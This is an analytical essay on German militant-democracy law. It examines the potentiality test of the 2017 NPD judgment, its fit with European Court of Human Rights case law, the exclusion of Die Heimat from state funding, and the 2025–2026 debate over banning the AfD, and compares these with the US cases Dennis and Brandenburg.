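This requirement makes sense because politicians could otherwise use any angry protest as evidence for a ban. Still, a mayor's resignation after such an announcement is the kind of harm the second route is meant to prevent. The judges acknowledged that intimidation by NPD members could cause understandable fear, but they considered the incidents too few and isolated to justify a ban and left them to the police and criminal courts.

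### Why possible, and not probable

The Court abandoned the KPD rule because the state may ban a party only as far as protecting the constitution requires. The constitution does not need protection from a party whose efforts are hopeless. The Bundesrat had argued that it was enough for a party's statements to aim at political action, but the judges replied that every party's statements do.

They were equally unwilling to wait until a party was likely to succeed. A ban is meant to stop a specific danger from arising, and the framers of the Basic Law had seen a party destroy a democracy after growing for years. *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime* (Molier and Rijpkema, 2018) also quotes a practical reason from the full German text. If the state had to wait for a specific danger, the party might by then be too strong for anyone to enforce the ban.

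The rise of the Nazi party is a useful check on this compromise. A court that considered only the party's electoral prospects in 1928 might well have found no potentiality. After the September 1930 election, its success was plainly possible, although few people could have shown it was probable. The new German test would have allowed a ban then, while a test of probability might not have. The party's paramilitary force, the SA, was also fighting in the streets before 1930, so a court could have used the second route, violence, even while the party's vote was small. That route therefore covers much of what a forecast based on votes would have missed.

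Molier and Rijpkema report a criticism by the legal scholar Thorsten Kingreen, who believes that the Court has in effect required a concrete danger after all, because it wants specific evidence about an individual party. His argument seems to confuse the evidence with what it must prove. The evidence has to be specific, but it need only show that success is possible, which is considerably less than a concrete danger.

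### Whether Strasbourg would accept the test

The European Court of Human Rights requires plausible evidence that the risk to democracy is sufficiently imminent. Some German scholars had concluded from this that a state must wait until a specific danger exists before banning a party. The Federal Constitutional Court rejected this reading and held that its own standard was no less strict than the European one.

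The Federal Constitutional Court pointed out that the European Court of Human Rights had accepted the bans on Batasuna and another Basque party without basing its decision on their size. The European Court also allows states to act preventively, gives them some freedom to choose when, and takes a country's history into account. The German judges argued that their country's experience of the Nazi party's rise justifies acting while a party's success is merely possible.

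Schuldt finds none of this convincing. He argues that the Basque parties lost because of their links to terrorism, so the European Court did not have to consider whether they might gain power. He thinks the European Court needs the imminence test only for parties that pursue anti-democratic aims peacefully. He adds that the European Court allows states only limited discretion over party bans and that arguments from history weaken with time. In a 2005 case about Romanian communists, it held that historical context cannot by itself justify a restriction. Schuldt concludes that potentiality falls short of the European standard and appears to contradict it.

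He is mostly right about the Basque cases, although he separates the two grounds more neatly than the Strasbourg judges did. They also cited the imminence test in the Batasuna case. Because the violence there was already under way, the case offers little guidance on how close a peaceful party must be to power before it can be banned.

The German judges have a better argument about the meaning of "imminent" than Schuldt allows. When Turkey banned the Welfare Party, the next general election was not due for about three years, and the European Court still found the danger sufficiently imminent. The Court evidently does not require an imminent danger to be immediate. But the Welfare Party had a real chance of governing alone, which is much more than a possibility that cannot be ruled out. Schuldt notes that it is the only party the European Court has considered an imminent risk because of its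 political strength.

The two tests would probably give the same answer for a party as strong as the Welfare Party or as weak as the NPD, but could differ for a party in between. A growing party with 8 per cent of the vote and no coalition partner might have enough potential to be banned in Germany, while the Strasbourg court might find the danger too remote.

Molier and Rijpkema are more cautious than Schuldt. They think the German court has moved closer to the European Court of Human Rights, and that the European Court would probably have considered a ban on the NPD premature. They leave open whether the European Court would accept the potentiality test itself. It has not had to decide, because Germany has not banned a party under the new test.

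A smaller dispute concerns proportionality. Theil (2017), in *A Vote of Confidence for the German Democratic Order*, finds the German refusal to apply a separate proportionality test somewhat at odds with the Strasbourg case law. The Federal Constitutional Court argued that the European Court usually finds a ban proportionate once it has found a pressing social need. The exceptions concerned Turkish parties in which individual members had approved of violence. In the German judges' view, such parties would not meet the conditions for a ban in Germany either, because a few members' statements do not show a general tendency of the party. This is a reasonable answer for those cases, but it does not help a party that meets every German condition when a milder sanction would be enough.

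### Vagueness, weakness and delay

Critics have also asked whether the new test makes sense, aside from whether it is compatible with European law. Molier and Rijpkema accept the Court's decision to consider a party's chances but note that it said little about how to weigh the factors. They ask how many seats in parliament would be enough for a ban, and whether a party with many seats still has potential if every other party refuses to govern with it. A party with few seats might still have a strong influence through agitation.

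They consider the vagueness tolerable because the test gives parties more protection than they had before. Under the 1956 rule, a party that is now unsure whether it has enough potential would already have been open to a ban. This is a good answer for the parties, but it is less helpful to a government deciding whether to apply for a ban, because a failed application can be a triumph for the party and a new one must rely on new facts. Since the NPD was so far below the threshold, the judgment offers little guidance on a party of moderate strength.

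The test can also seem to reward a party for staying weak, because the case for a ban grows stronger as the party persuades more voters. Schuldt describes the NPD's choice after the judgment as staying insignificant or changing its programme, since it would risk a ban if it grew without changing. He quotes the legal scholar Jure Vidmar's observation that the imminence of the threat in the Welfare Party case came partly from the will of the people.

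This is uncomfortable, but a party that respects the three core principles keeps its rights however many votes it wins. The objection is stronger against the timing, because by the time a party is strong enough to be banned, a ban takes away the first choice of many more voters.

Weakness does not always protect an organisation from a ban. In 1993, according to Meier, the Federal Government applied for a ban on the Free German Workers' Party, a neo-Nazi group with a few hundred members. The Court rejected the application because it considered the group too small to be a party. Only parties have the special protection of Article 21, so the state can ban other associations on less strict grounds and without going to the Constitutional Court. The NPD was large enough to count as a party and have this protection, but small enough to escape a ban.

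The opposite worry is that potentiality makes the state act too late. Molier and Rijpkema distinguish the danger a party poses to democracy from the harm a ban may do, for example by pushing supporters towards violence. They imagine an anti-democratic party with 15 of the 100 seats in parliament and no prospect of joining a government. A court concerned with the danger to democracy might wait, while one concerned with the effects of a ban might think it already too late, because the party has many followers who could resist. The Court considered only the danger to democracy, apart from remarking that a ban on a very strong party might be unenforceable.

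Potentiality reduces this problem because it allows action well before a party is likely to win, but slow proceedings bring some of it back. The second NPD case took three years and about six weeks from application to judgment. At that speed, a German court that received an application on election day in September 1930 would have ruled at the end of October 1933, nine months after Hitler became chancellor. A government that wants a timely ban must therefore apply while the party's potential is still in doubt and hope that the evidence is strong enough by the time the court rules.

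Theil nevertheless welcomes the ruling as a sign of confidence in a mature democracy that can fight extremists mainly through politics. This is a plausible reading of the German case, but mature democracies do not usually seem more restrained. Schuldt cites research by Angela Bourne and Fernando Casal Bértoa, who found that established and new democracies have banned parties at about the same rate.

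### Cutting off the money

After the judgment, the NPD continued to receive public money even though the Constitutional Court had found it hostile to the constitution. German parties receive state funding based on their election results and the donations and membership fees they collect. Molier and Rijpkema report that the NPD received 1.3 million euros in 2015, out of about 160 million for all parties. Critics also complained, according to Theil, that the ruling's third category between lawful and unconstitutional parties would create new uncertainty.

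The judges held that the Basic Law, as it stood, allowed no sanction milder than a ban, but that parliament could amend it to allow one. The Court's president, Andreas Voßkuhle, alluded to the possibility of excluding such parties from funding when he announced the judgment. Two weeks later, the state of Lower Saxony proposed an amendment. Both houses approved a new Article 21(3) by two-thirds majorities, and it was in force by the end of July 2017.

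The new paragraph excludes anti-constitutional parties from state funding and ends the tax advantages for them and their donors. Only the Constitutional Court can order the exclusion. It lasts six years, can be renewed any number of times, and also covers substitute parties.

Potentiality does not apply to funding exclusion because the two provisions are worded differently. Article 21(2) allows a ban on parties that *darauf ausgehen*, or seek, to undermine or abolish the free democratic basic order. Article 21(3) excludes from state funding parties that are *darauf ausgerichtet*, or oriented towards doing so. The Court had read the need for possible success into *darauf ausgehen*, and parliament avoided that requirement by using a different expression for funding. A party whose aims and activities are directed against the basic order can therefore lose its funding even if it has no chance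 of success.

A ban removes a party from political competition, so the state has to show that it needs protection from that party. Withdrawing a subsidy leaves the party free to campaign, stand for election and raise its own money. A state can reasonably refuse to pay for an attack on its constitution even if the attack is bound to fail. Molier and Rijpkema also argue from proportionality that a milder sanction for lesser threats lets the state reserve the ban for serious ones.

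Some legal scholars fear that the milder sanction of cutting public funding will in effect ban a party. In 2013 membership fees and donations made up only about 43 per cent of the NPD's income. Jörn Ipsen and Kingreen, whom Molier and Rijpkema cite, argue that a party which depends on public money may not survive without it. The state could then get rid of a weak party without proving it was dangerous, which would undo much of what the 2017 judgment had achieved.

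Schuldt shares this concern and adds a constitutional objection. The Basic Law guarantees parties equal chances, and he thinks this equality belongs to the principle of democracy, which no amendment may touch. Defenders of the amendment reply that the Constitutional Court's exclusive power to order an exclusion prevents abuse. This protects against a government that wants to cut off its rivals' funding, but the inequality remains. State funding depends partly on votes, so votes still bring money to other parties but not to an excluded one.

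### The ruling against Die Heimat

DW's *Top German court strips financing of extreme-right party* recounts that the Federal Government and both houses of parliament applied in 2019 to exclude the party from state funding. The proceedings took four and a half years, longer than the second ban case. The party changed its name to Die Heimat in 2023, while the case was pending.

On 23 January 2024 the Federal Constitutional Court excluded the party from state funding for six years. The decision was unanimous and the first under Article 21(3), according to a briefing from the parliament of Rhineland-Palatinate, *Ausschluss der Partei Die Heimat (vormals NPD) von der Parteienfinanzierung* (2024). In its summary, *The party Die Heimat (previously NPD) is excluded from state funding* (2024), the Court describes the exclusion as covering parties "oriented towards" undermining or abolishing the free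 democratic basic order. Euronews (2024) reports that the Court's vice-president again called the party's political concept incompatible with human dignity. The 2017 finding about the party's aims thus still held, but the lack of prospects that had prevented a ban did not protect its funding.

Verfassungsblog's *Kein Geld ist auch eine Lösung* (2024) notes that the Court also stressed the close connection between excluding a party from funding and banning it. This connection limits the new sanction. The state still has to prove that a party is working against the same narrow core, so it cannot use Article 21(3) against a party that is merely radical or unpleasant.

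The ruling's immediate financial effect was small. JURIST's *German Constitutional Court bans state funding for far-right party* (2024) reports that Die Heimat had received no direct funding in recent years because it was too small. The same weakness had saved it from a ban in 2017. The ruling did affect the party's private income, because donors and members could no longer deduct their payments to it from their taxes. The Bayerische Staatsregierung, the government of Bavaria, welcomed this change.

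The party's survival without direct funding is some evidence that cutting a party's funding is not a ban in disguise, but the evidence is weak because the party had become too small to lose much. A larger party could lose far more. The Social Democrats received 50.8 million euros from the state in 2016, compared with the NPD's 1.14 million. An anti-constitutional party of that size would also find it much harder to claim that it could not succeed, so the state could apply to ban it as well as to cut its funding.

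## Alternative for Germany: the threshold applied to a large party

The judges declined to ban the NPD because they saw no weighty evidence that it could achieve its aims. Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party founded in 2013, is too large for that reasoning to apply. The dispute over the AfD is about what its aims are and whether its most radical politicians speak for the whole party. Germany's domestic intelligence agency and an administrative court gave different answers in 2025 and 2026. In early December 2026, politicians were still arguing about whether to prepare an application for a ban, and there were no reports of one being filed.

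### A party that can win

The AfD won 4.7 per cent of the vote in its first federal election in 2013, 12.6 per cent in 2017 and 20.8 per cent in February 2025. It is now the largest opposition party in the Bundestag and sits in 15 of the 16 state parliaments. *German intelligence must pause extremist label for AfD* (Shelton and Hallam, 2026) reports that a year after the 2025 election the party was second in national polls and stood at or near 20 per cent in two western states where it had long been weaker.

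The AfD had its best result in September 2026 in the eastern state of Saxony-Anhalt, where it won 43.8 per cent (Radio Hamburg, *Senator Grote unterstützt Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*), more than twice its 2021 share. Its candidate, Ulrich Siegmund, was due to stand for election as state premier on 8 December. If he won, Germany could have its first AfD interior minister by the spring (dpa-AFX, *Bei der Innenministerkonferenz steht ein blauer Elefant im Raum*, 2026).

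The potentiality test requires only weighty indications that success is possible. Article 21(2) covers undermining the basic order as well as abolishing it, so governing a small state could count, even though it is far from abolishing democracy in the whole country. A state government runs the police, the schools and its own intelligence service. Molier and Rijpkema asked whether a party with many seats still has potential if every other party refuses to govern with it. With the AfD at 43.8 per cent, such a refusal may no longer keep it out of office.

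### The classification of May 2025

The Federal Office for the Protection of the Constitution, the intelligence agency that monitors extremists, classifies groups at three levels. It announced in January 2019 that it was examining the AfD, and later treated it as a suspected case. On 2 May 2025 it moved the party to the highest level, "confirmed right-wing extremist". The Cologne administrative court (VG Köln) reproduced the agency's statement in its decision, *Verfassungsschutz darf Alternative für Deutschland vorläufig nicht als gesichert extremistische Bestrebung einstufen* (VG Köln, 2026).

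The agency's main charge was that the AfD defines the German people by ethnic descent and wants to give some groups a lesser legal status. For example, it said the party does not regard German citizens with roots in mainly Muslim countries as equal members of the people. The Constitutional Court had found much the same idea in the NPD. The agency's review covered about three years and drew on the AfD's programme, statements by senior politicians across the country and the party's ties to other extremists.

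The AfD sued three days later, and the agency suspended the new label until the court ruled. The party argued that it used "the German people" only descriptively and that politicians from the Christian Democratic parties said similar things. It also pointed out that seven of its sixteen state associations had no classification. According to the AfD, a court in an earlier case had found no clear demand in its programme for legal discrimination against German citizens. The government replied that a party's real aims cannot be inferred from a deliberately cautious programme, an argument that goes back to the SRP case.

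Much of the argument concerned the AfD's demand for the "remigration" of millions of people. The party said it meant lawful returns, and reached a figure above two million by adding people from Syria, Afghanistan and Ukraine to those already obliged to leave. The government called this calculation an afterthought and argued that the demand made sense only if the state sent people home in groups, without examining their individual cases. It also cited the AfD politician Maximilian Krah, who had spoken of seven million "culturally foreign" people. If Krah meant to include German citizens, his remark is much closer to what the NPD wanted than the party's explanation is, but it was only one politician's remark.

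### The Cologne decision of February 2026

VG Köln ruled on the party's emergency application on 26 February 2026. Before the agency may call a party confirmed extremist, there must be sufficient certainty, not just indications, of anti-constitutional efforts, and those efforts must dominate the party's overall character. The court was sufficiently certain that such efforts existed within the AfD, but did not find that they shaped the party strongly enough to give it an anti-constitutional basic tendency overall. It ordered the agency to stop using the label until the main case is decided.

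*Parteiverbot und „politisches Ermessen“ am Beispiel der AfD* (Koch 2026) quotes the judges' finding that the AfD openly makes some demands that are incompatible with human dignity. According to Shelton and Hallam, these included bans on minarets and on the Muslim call to prayer. On the more serious charge, that the AfD would give citizens from immigrant families a lesser legal status, the judges found reasonable suspicion but not certainty.

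The decision is provisional, though the judges examined the case more closely than they usually do in emergency proceedings. They reasoned that secret surveillance could not be undone if the party eventually won its case. inSüdthüringen's *Sorge um Datenzugriff* notes that the AfD's status as a suspected case already allowed covert methods, so this danger was not entirely new. The hearing in the main case is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

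The decision hurts the case for a ban. Like the milder measure, a ban requires a basic tendency of the whole party, but it also requires systematic action towards the party's aims, so evidence too weak for the milder measure would probably be too weak for a ban. Still, the AfD's lawyer, Ralf Höcker, went too far when he declared that a ban was now "off the table". The judges were applying the law on intelligence agencies, and the Constitutional Court would hear its own evidence.

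### The Society for Civil Rights report

In June 2026 the Society for Civil Rights (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, GFF), an organisation that brings test cases on civil liberties, published a long report intended to fill this gap. Its eight authors examined the AfD's basic programme, election manifestos, parliamentary motions and statements by party officials, according to the Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Gutachten* (2026). They concluded that an application for a ban had a good chance of success, mainly because the party violates human dignity and the principle of democracy.

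The authors cite the AfD's inaction as part of their evidence that the radicals speak for the whole party. news.at's *Gutachten* recounts that they found no remaining group within the party that publicly and consistently opposes the radicals. The AfD often expels members, but not those most prominent for anti-constitutional positions, among whom the GFF counts Krah and the party's co-chair, Alice Weidel. The party also bars members of listed extremist organisations from joining, but the authors say its leaders still cooperate with such groups informally.

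The evidence about Weidel matters more than the lack of opposition to the party's radicals. A party may tolerate its radicals because it agrees with them or because it fears a split, so its silence is ambiguous evidence. But courts generally attribute a leader's own words to the party. If Weidel holds the positions the GFF describes, the remaining question is whether her statements show that she wants to take equal rights away from citizens, or only that she is hostile to immigrants and Islam.

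The GFF report also describes threats to the rule of law. It concludes from statements about the former chancellor Angela Merkel and others that the AfD wants politically motivated prosecutions, and it criticises officials' attacks on particular judges and prosecutors. Seeking such prosecutions would violate another part of the core that Article 21(2) protects, so a case against the AfD need not depend entirely on its idea of the people. The GFF paid for the report with private donations. No court has yet tested it, and the AfD would certainly contest its choice of quotations.

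### Banning four state associations

In late August 2026, the Social Democrat Boris Pistorius and the Green politician Cem Özdemir called for a ban application as soon as possible, focused on the AfD's associations in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. They argued that large parts of the party now define the nation by blood, despise democracy and cannot be countered by political debate alone (Deutschlandfunk, 2026).

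The Federal Constitutional Court Act allows a partial ban, in which the Court limits its finding to a legally or organisationally independent part of a party. Thuringia's interior minister, Georg Maier, proposed this the day after the Cologne decision. He argued that the classification of his state's AfD association was already final, according to Deutschlandfunk's *CDU-Innenpolitiker Henrichmann mahnt zu Zurückhaltung mit Blick auf mögliches AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026). By December 2026, the intelligence services of five states had classified their AfD associations as confirmed extremist.

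The proposal avoids the main difficulty in Cologne, because a basic tendency is easier to prove for one radical association than for a varied national party. It would also let AfD voters elsewhere in Germany keep their first choice, but it would take that choice away in the region where most people would miss it. And the federal party could found a new branch there unless the Court treated it as a forbidden substitute.

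There is also a tension in the argument for banning only the four associations. If they are separate enough for the Court to judge them alone, their radicalism is weaker evidence about the AfD as a whole, but if they dominate the federal party, there is little reason to leave the rest of it in place.

### The dispute over a working group

Federal and state interior ministers set up a working group on the AfD in 2025. It dealt with the consequences of the agency's classification, such as whether party members could keep gun licences or public-service jobs, and its brief did not include a ban. At the end of September 2026, the leaders of the Social Democratic parliamentary groups demanded a new group before the end of the year. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that Hendrik Wüst, the Christian Democratic premier of North Rhine-Westphalia, was open to the idea. Chancellor Friedrich Merz, also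 a Christian Democrat, was sceptical and called the legal hurdles very high.

In November, the campaign organisation Campact announced that it had collected more than a million signatures for a review of whether to ban the AfD (Deutschlandfunk, *Mehr als eine Million Unterschriften für Prüfung von AfD-Verbot*, 2026). Three Social Democratic interior ministers then called for such a review ahead of a conference of interior ministers in Hamburg. One of them, Eva Högl of Bremen, wanted a group to prepare an application and assess its chances (Deutschlandfunk, *SPD-Ressortchefs fordern Prüfung von AfD-Verbotsverfahren*, 2026).

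The proposal did not reach the conference's official agenda because too few Christian Democrats supported it. The federal interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that the aim should be to defeat the AfD by governing well, not by banning it. Jan Redmann, his counterpart in Brandenburg, objected that even the first step, classifying the federal party, was not in place, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Antrag auf AfD-Verbotsverfahren vor Innenministerkonferenz weiter umstritten* (2026). The conference ended on 4 December without a decision on the AfD. Knauth's *IMK ohne AfD-Beschluss* (2026) reports that the conference chairman, Andy Grote, said the ministers had agreed on no further steps.

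The ministers prepared for an AfD colleague by dropping their unanimity rule, so 13 of the 16 states can now outvote the others. The Bundestag also passed a reform that allows the intelligence services to restrict cooperation with a single state if it would seriously endanger vital security interests. These measures limit what an AfD minister could do to the rest of the country, but they do little to protect people in Saxony-Anhalt.

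Weidel expects the other parties to seek a ban in 2027 and says they are collecting votes in the Bundesrat, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Verpflichtung aus der Verfassung* (2026). She has an interest in saying so, since the prospect of a ban can mobilise her supporters.

### Too small, then too large

Koch, a professor of public law in Berlin, thinks the combined treatment of the NPD and the AfD makes party bans absurd. The state may not ban a small party, because it has too little potential to achieve its aims. If politicians may also decline to act against a large party because so many people support it, a party could escape a ban by growing quickly through the range in between.

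Under constitutional law a party can be too small to ban, but whether it is too large to ban is a political judgement. The Constitutional Court set no upper limit on size in 2017, so the AfD's size is no legal barrier to a ban. Its size could protect it only if politicians chose not to apply for one because of it.

The AfD's history also suggests that size is only part of the problem. With 12.6 per cent of the vote in 2017, the party might well have had enough potential for a ban, and a ban would have affected far fewer voters than one today. But the intelligence agency had not yet announced that it was examining the party. Grote describes an "impressive history of radicalisation", and if he is right, the AfD became more extreme as it grew. It may therefore never have been both small enough to ban easily and radical enough to ban lawfully. A lower threshold for potentiality would not have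 helped, because proof of the party's aims was missing.

### For and against a ban

Supporters of a ban argue that the AfD threatens equal citizenship and is now close to real power. Maier points out that its members already sit on the panel that oversees Saxony-Anhalt's intelligence service, which gives them access to highly sensitive information. Many politicians would rather defeat the party in debate. Koch doubts that this can work if, as surveys suggest, a considerable share of its voters hold far-right views. He may be right about those voters, but the AfD also needs other voters to win a majority, who may still be open to persuasion.

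Opponents answer that a ban would also hit the party's voters. More than ten million people voted for the AfD in 2025, while about 600,000 voted for the KPD in the last federal election before its ban. The constitutional lawyer Christoph Möllers, who took part in the second NPD case, thinks people overestimate the risk of losing a ban case and underestimate the risks of winning one. After a ban, the parliament of Saxony-Anhalt would lose almost half its members, which would call its legitimacy into question. *AfD-Finanzen im Visier*, an article in the right-wing magazine *Freilich*, relays Möllers's interview with the weekly *Die Zeit*.

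AfD voters could take part in a new election to fill the parliament again, but they would still have lost their first choice, and it is hard to predict whom they would support instead. The number of seats lost could also make a ban harder to defend before the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. The court accepted the Welfare Party's ban partly because most of the party's deputies kept their seats, whereas a German ban would remove every AfD member from the Bundestag.

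Möllers now prefers to exclude the party from state funding. The AfD would keep its seats and could still stand for election, but would lose a large part of its income. He would use this sanction against a party that is too strong to ban, although parliament created it for parties that were too weak. It would not be much easier to obtain than a ban, because the state would still have to prove everything except potentiality, which is the easiest part of a case against the AfD.

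Another worry is that a ban would turn the AfD into a martyr. Its leaders celebrated the Cologne decision as a victory for democracy, and Weidel's co-chair expected it to help the party in two state elections that March. A failed ban application would help it far more. But the AfD can claim to be persecuted with or without an application. It more than doubled its vote in Saxony-Anhalt without facing one, so holding back has not stopped its growth, though nobody can say how it would have done during a trial.

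The proceedings would also be slow. The second NPD case took just over three years, and at that speed an application in January 2027 would lead to a judgment in February 2030, about a year after the next regular federal election. It would therefore be unwise to rely on a ban to keep the AfD out of government, though the delay is a poor reason to postpone an application that one intends to make anyway. Waiting for a final ruling on the classification could add years of delay, since the dispute over the AfD's status as a suspected case went through three courts between 2021 and 2025.

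Evidence remains the most serious obstacle. Saxony's interior minister, Armin Schuster, complains that the debate ignores how much higher the hurdle is for a ban than it was in Cologne. The state would also have to remove its informants from the AfD's leadership before applying, or risk repeating the failure of 2003. According to the AfD, Brandenburg's interior minister has said that the party and its former youth wing contain a two-digit number of active informants. The government says its 2025 assessment used no secretly obtained material, which would make that part of the case easier to defend.

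### Whether anyone has a duty to apply

The Constitutional Court has held since the KPD case that the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the Federal Government have political discretion over whether to apply for a ban. In 1975 it said that fighting a hostile party with arguments instead was constitutionally legitimate, and in 2024 it mentioned the discretion again in passing. Maier disagrees and calls an application a constitutional obligation, though he admits that he is not certain it would succeed.

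Koch makes the legal argument for this view. Article 21(2) states flatly that parties with certain aims are unconstitutional. Enforcing this requires a ruling from the Court, but in his view the constitution was never meant to let such parties compete for power. Since the potentiality test already exempts harmless parties, he finds it implausible that the state is allowed to stand by indefinitely while a party that could succeed works against the basic order.

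Koch's opponents point out that the Federal Constitutional Court Act says only that the three bodies "can" apply. He replies that this wording identifies who is entitled to apply, and that an ordinary statute could not override the constitution anyway. He answers the objection that no court could enforce a duty to apply by arguing that state bodies can have unenforceable duties. Other scholars are divided. Rudolf Streinz shares much of Koch's position, while Markus Ogorek defends the bodies' discretion over whether to apply.

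Koch also argues that the uncertainty is unfair to the party. Officials may warn the public against the AfD, yet the state must fund and serve it like any other party. In January 2026 a court upheld a school's refusal to let a pupil do an internship with an AfD member of the Bundestag, because the intelligence service had classified the member's state association as extremist. Only the Constitutional Court may decide that a party is unconstitutional, but in practice people are already disadvantaged because an agency thinks so. A ruling either way could end the uncertainty.

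He wants the three bodies to have a duty to apply only when an application has a high chance of success. They would first have to estimate that chance, and could consider the political damage if the application failed. The law would then depend on the chance that the case succeeds as well as the chance that the party does. The AfD's chance of power rose sharply in 2026, while the Cologne decision made its defeat in court look less likely.

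Koch, however, does not allow for the damage a successful ban might do. The Constitutional Court cannot consider that damage, since it applies no separate test of proportionality. If the applicants had to ignore it too, no German institution could weigh the loss of half a parliament against the danger from the party. This is a good reason to keep the applicants' political discretion, despite the risk that politicians will use it to avoid an unpopular decision or to get rid of a rival.

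Discretion over whether to start proceedings is a weaker excuse for not examining the evidence at all. Maurer and Spahr, whom Koch cites on the other side of the debate, accept that the three bodies may decide freely but think they must at least consider the matter. Koch concludes only that they should actively examine whether to start proceedings against the AfD. Both sides therefore support an examination, which is roughly what the interior ministers declined to undertake in Hamburg.

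## The legal thresholds compared

German and European judges largely agree on which aims are anti-democratic. As Molier and Rijpkema observe in *Germany's New Militant Democracy Regime*, the two courts differ mainly on how likely a party must be to succeed, and how soon, before a state may act. Two American cases concerned criminal punishment for political speech rather than party bans, but the judges also had to decide how much danger justifies restricting political freedom. They gave nearly opposite answers in 1951 and 1969.

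### Dennis and Brandenburg

In 1948 prosecutors charged eleven leaders of the American Communist Party with conspiracy under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate the violent overthrow of the government or to organise a group that did so. The prosecutors alleged no act of violence. The jury convicted all eleven, and all but one received five years in prison and a fine of $10,000. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two in *Dennis v. United States* (1951).

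The usual test was "clear and present danger", which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes formulated in 1919. According to the encyclopedia entry *Dennis v. United States 341 U.S. 494 (1951)*, the government had offered no evidence of a present danger of communist revolution. MTSU's *Dennis v. United States* recounts that Judge Learned Hand, who had heard the case on appeal, asked how long a government that discovers a revolutionary conspiracy must wait before acting. He proposed that courts ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction of speech needed to avoid the danger. Chief Justice Fred Vinson adopted this wording in an opinion that three other justices joined.

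Under Hand's test, a grave harm can make up for a low probability. Vinson nevertheless rejected "success or probability of success" as the criterion. The two statements are compatible because he counted even a failed uprising as an evil, given the physical and political damage it would do. The government therefore had to show only a danger that the communists would attempt an uprising. This was easier than showing a danger that they would succeed, because the jury had already found that they intended to act as soon as circumstances allowed.

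Justice William O. Douglas dissented. He found no evidence in the record of the party's strength and doubted that the communists could carry a single village. In his view, free speech had already destroyed them as a political force. Douglas looked at the party's following in the United States, whereas Vinson had looked at its discipline and at world tensions.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had invited a television reporter to a rally. Film of the rally showed twelve hooded figures, some of them armed, around a burning cross. The leader said that "there might have to be some revengeance taken" if the government kept suppressing white people. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only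 if the advocacy aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so.

Under this test, a grave harm cannot make up for a danger that is remote or unlikely. The justices did not overrule Dennis but claimed in a footnote that it had rested on the same principle. This claim is hard to believe because Vinson had refused to make the government wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". The Rochester Institute of Technology commentary *Brandenburg v. Ohio* describes the 1969 ruling as still the controlling precedent on illegal advocacy.

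### The rulings side by side

The table shows what the judges required in each case. "None" means they did not make the point a condition, whatever the facts were.

| Ruling | Aims | Conduct | Probability | Nearness in time | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRP, 1952 | against the free democratic basic order | behaviour that proves the aims | none | none | dissolution, loss of all seats |
| KPD, 1956 | against the free democratic basic order | actively combative, aggressive attitude | none | none | dissolution, loss of all seats |
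| Welfare Party, 2003 | a society incompatible with democracy | acts and speeches attributable to the party | plausible evidence of a risk; the party had a real chance of governing alone | sufficiently imminent; the next regular election was about three years away | dissolution, loss of five seats |
| Batasuna, 2009 | a society incompatible with democracy | links to terrorism | chance of power not examined | violence already under way | dissolution |
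| NPD, 2017 | against a narrower core of the basic order | systematic action | success at least possible, on weighty evidence | no specific danger needed | none, ban refused |
| Die Heimat, 2024 | against the same narrow core | activity oriented towards those aims | none | none | six years without state funding or tax relief |
| Dennis, 1951 | violent overthrow of the government | conspiracy to advocate it | weighed against the gravity of the harm | no fixed limit | prison and fines |
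| Brandenburg, 1969 | lawless action | incitement | likely | imminent | none, conviction reversed |

The table leaves out the parties whose bans the European Court rejected, because those rulings mostly depended on the parties' peaceful aims or on how little effect a few members' words were likely to have.

The strictness of the test does not rise with the severity of the sanction. The American judges applied the strictest test in the table to one man's speech on a farm, while the German judges of 1956 dissolved a party with 600,000 voters without requiring that it have any chance of success. "Imminent" also covers very different periods. In Brandenburg, lawbreaking had to be about to happen, while in the Welfare Party case an election three years away was near enough.

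### A rule for illustration

A simple rule makes it easier to see what the judges disagreed about. No court uses it, and the numbers below are invented. A party, or any other option, is excluded if

q × p × r × H > C

where

- q is the probability that the judges have identified the party's aims correctly
- p is the chance that the party achieves those aims if nobody does anything about it
- r is the share of that chance which exclusion removes
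- H is the harm if the party succeeds
- C is the cost of excluding it, including the loss to its voters.

The left side is the harm that exclusion can be expected to prevent. Dividing both sides by q, r and H gives the exclusion threshold for p:

p* = C / (q × r × H)

If C is set at 1, H measures how many times worse the party's success would be than its exclusion. When H is 100, q is 0.9 and r is 0.5, the threshold p* is 1/45, or 2.2 per cent. If H rises to 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.22 per cent. If H stays at 100 but weaker evidence about the party's aims lowers q to 0.5, the threshold rises to 4 per cent.

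Like Hand's test, the rule multiplies gravity by probability. It also accounts for the chance that the judges are wrong about what the party wants and the chance that exclusion will not work, both of which Hand's wording omits.

### What the judges disagreed about

Treating H as unlimited lowers the threshold to zero, so that any chance of success, however small, justifies a ban. This is the KPD position. The German judges of 1956 did not argue in these terms, but Vinson came close when he called a society's protection from violent overthrow its "ultimate value", without which it could protect nothing else.

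Assuming unlimited harm, however, makes q irrelevant as well. A one-in-a-million suspicion about a party's aims would then be enough to ban it, and no judge in these cases believed that. A mistaken ban might also help to end democracy by giving later governments a precedent for dissolving their rivals. C would then be unlimited too, and the rule would not determine whether to ban the party.

The NPD judgment departs from the rule by requiring a minimum p, however large H is. The court set this minimum partly because of the drawbacks of a ban, which it described as "the sharpest weapon, albeit a double-edged one" (Federal Constitutional Court, 2017).

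The Welfare Party had a much better chance of success than the NPD judgment would require. Suppose a judge would ban a party only if it had at least an even chance of success. With H at 100, q at 0.9 and r at 0.5, this judge is acting as if a ban did 22.5 units of harm, nearly a quarter of the harm from losing democracy. That may be reasonable for a party with millions of voters. The judge might also require a high chance of success out of distrust of forecasts, and we can't tell from the result alone which reason applies.

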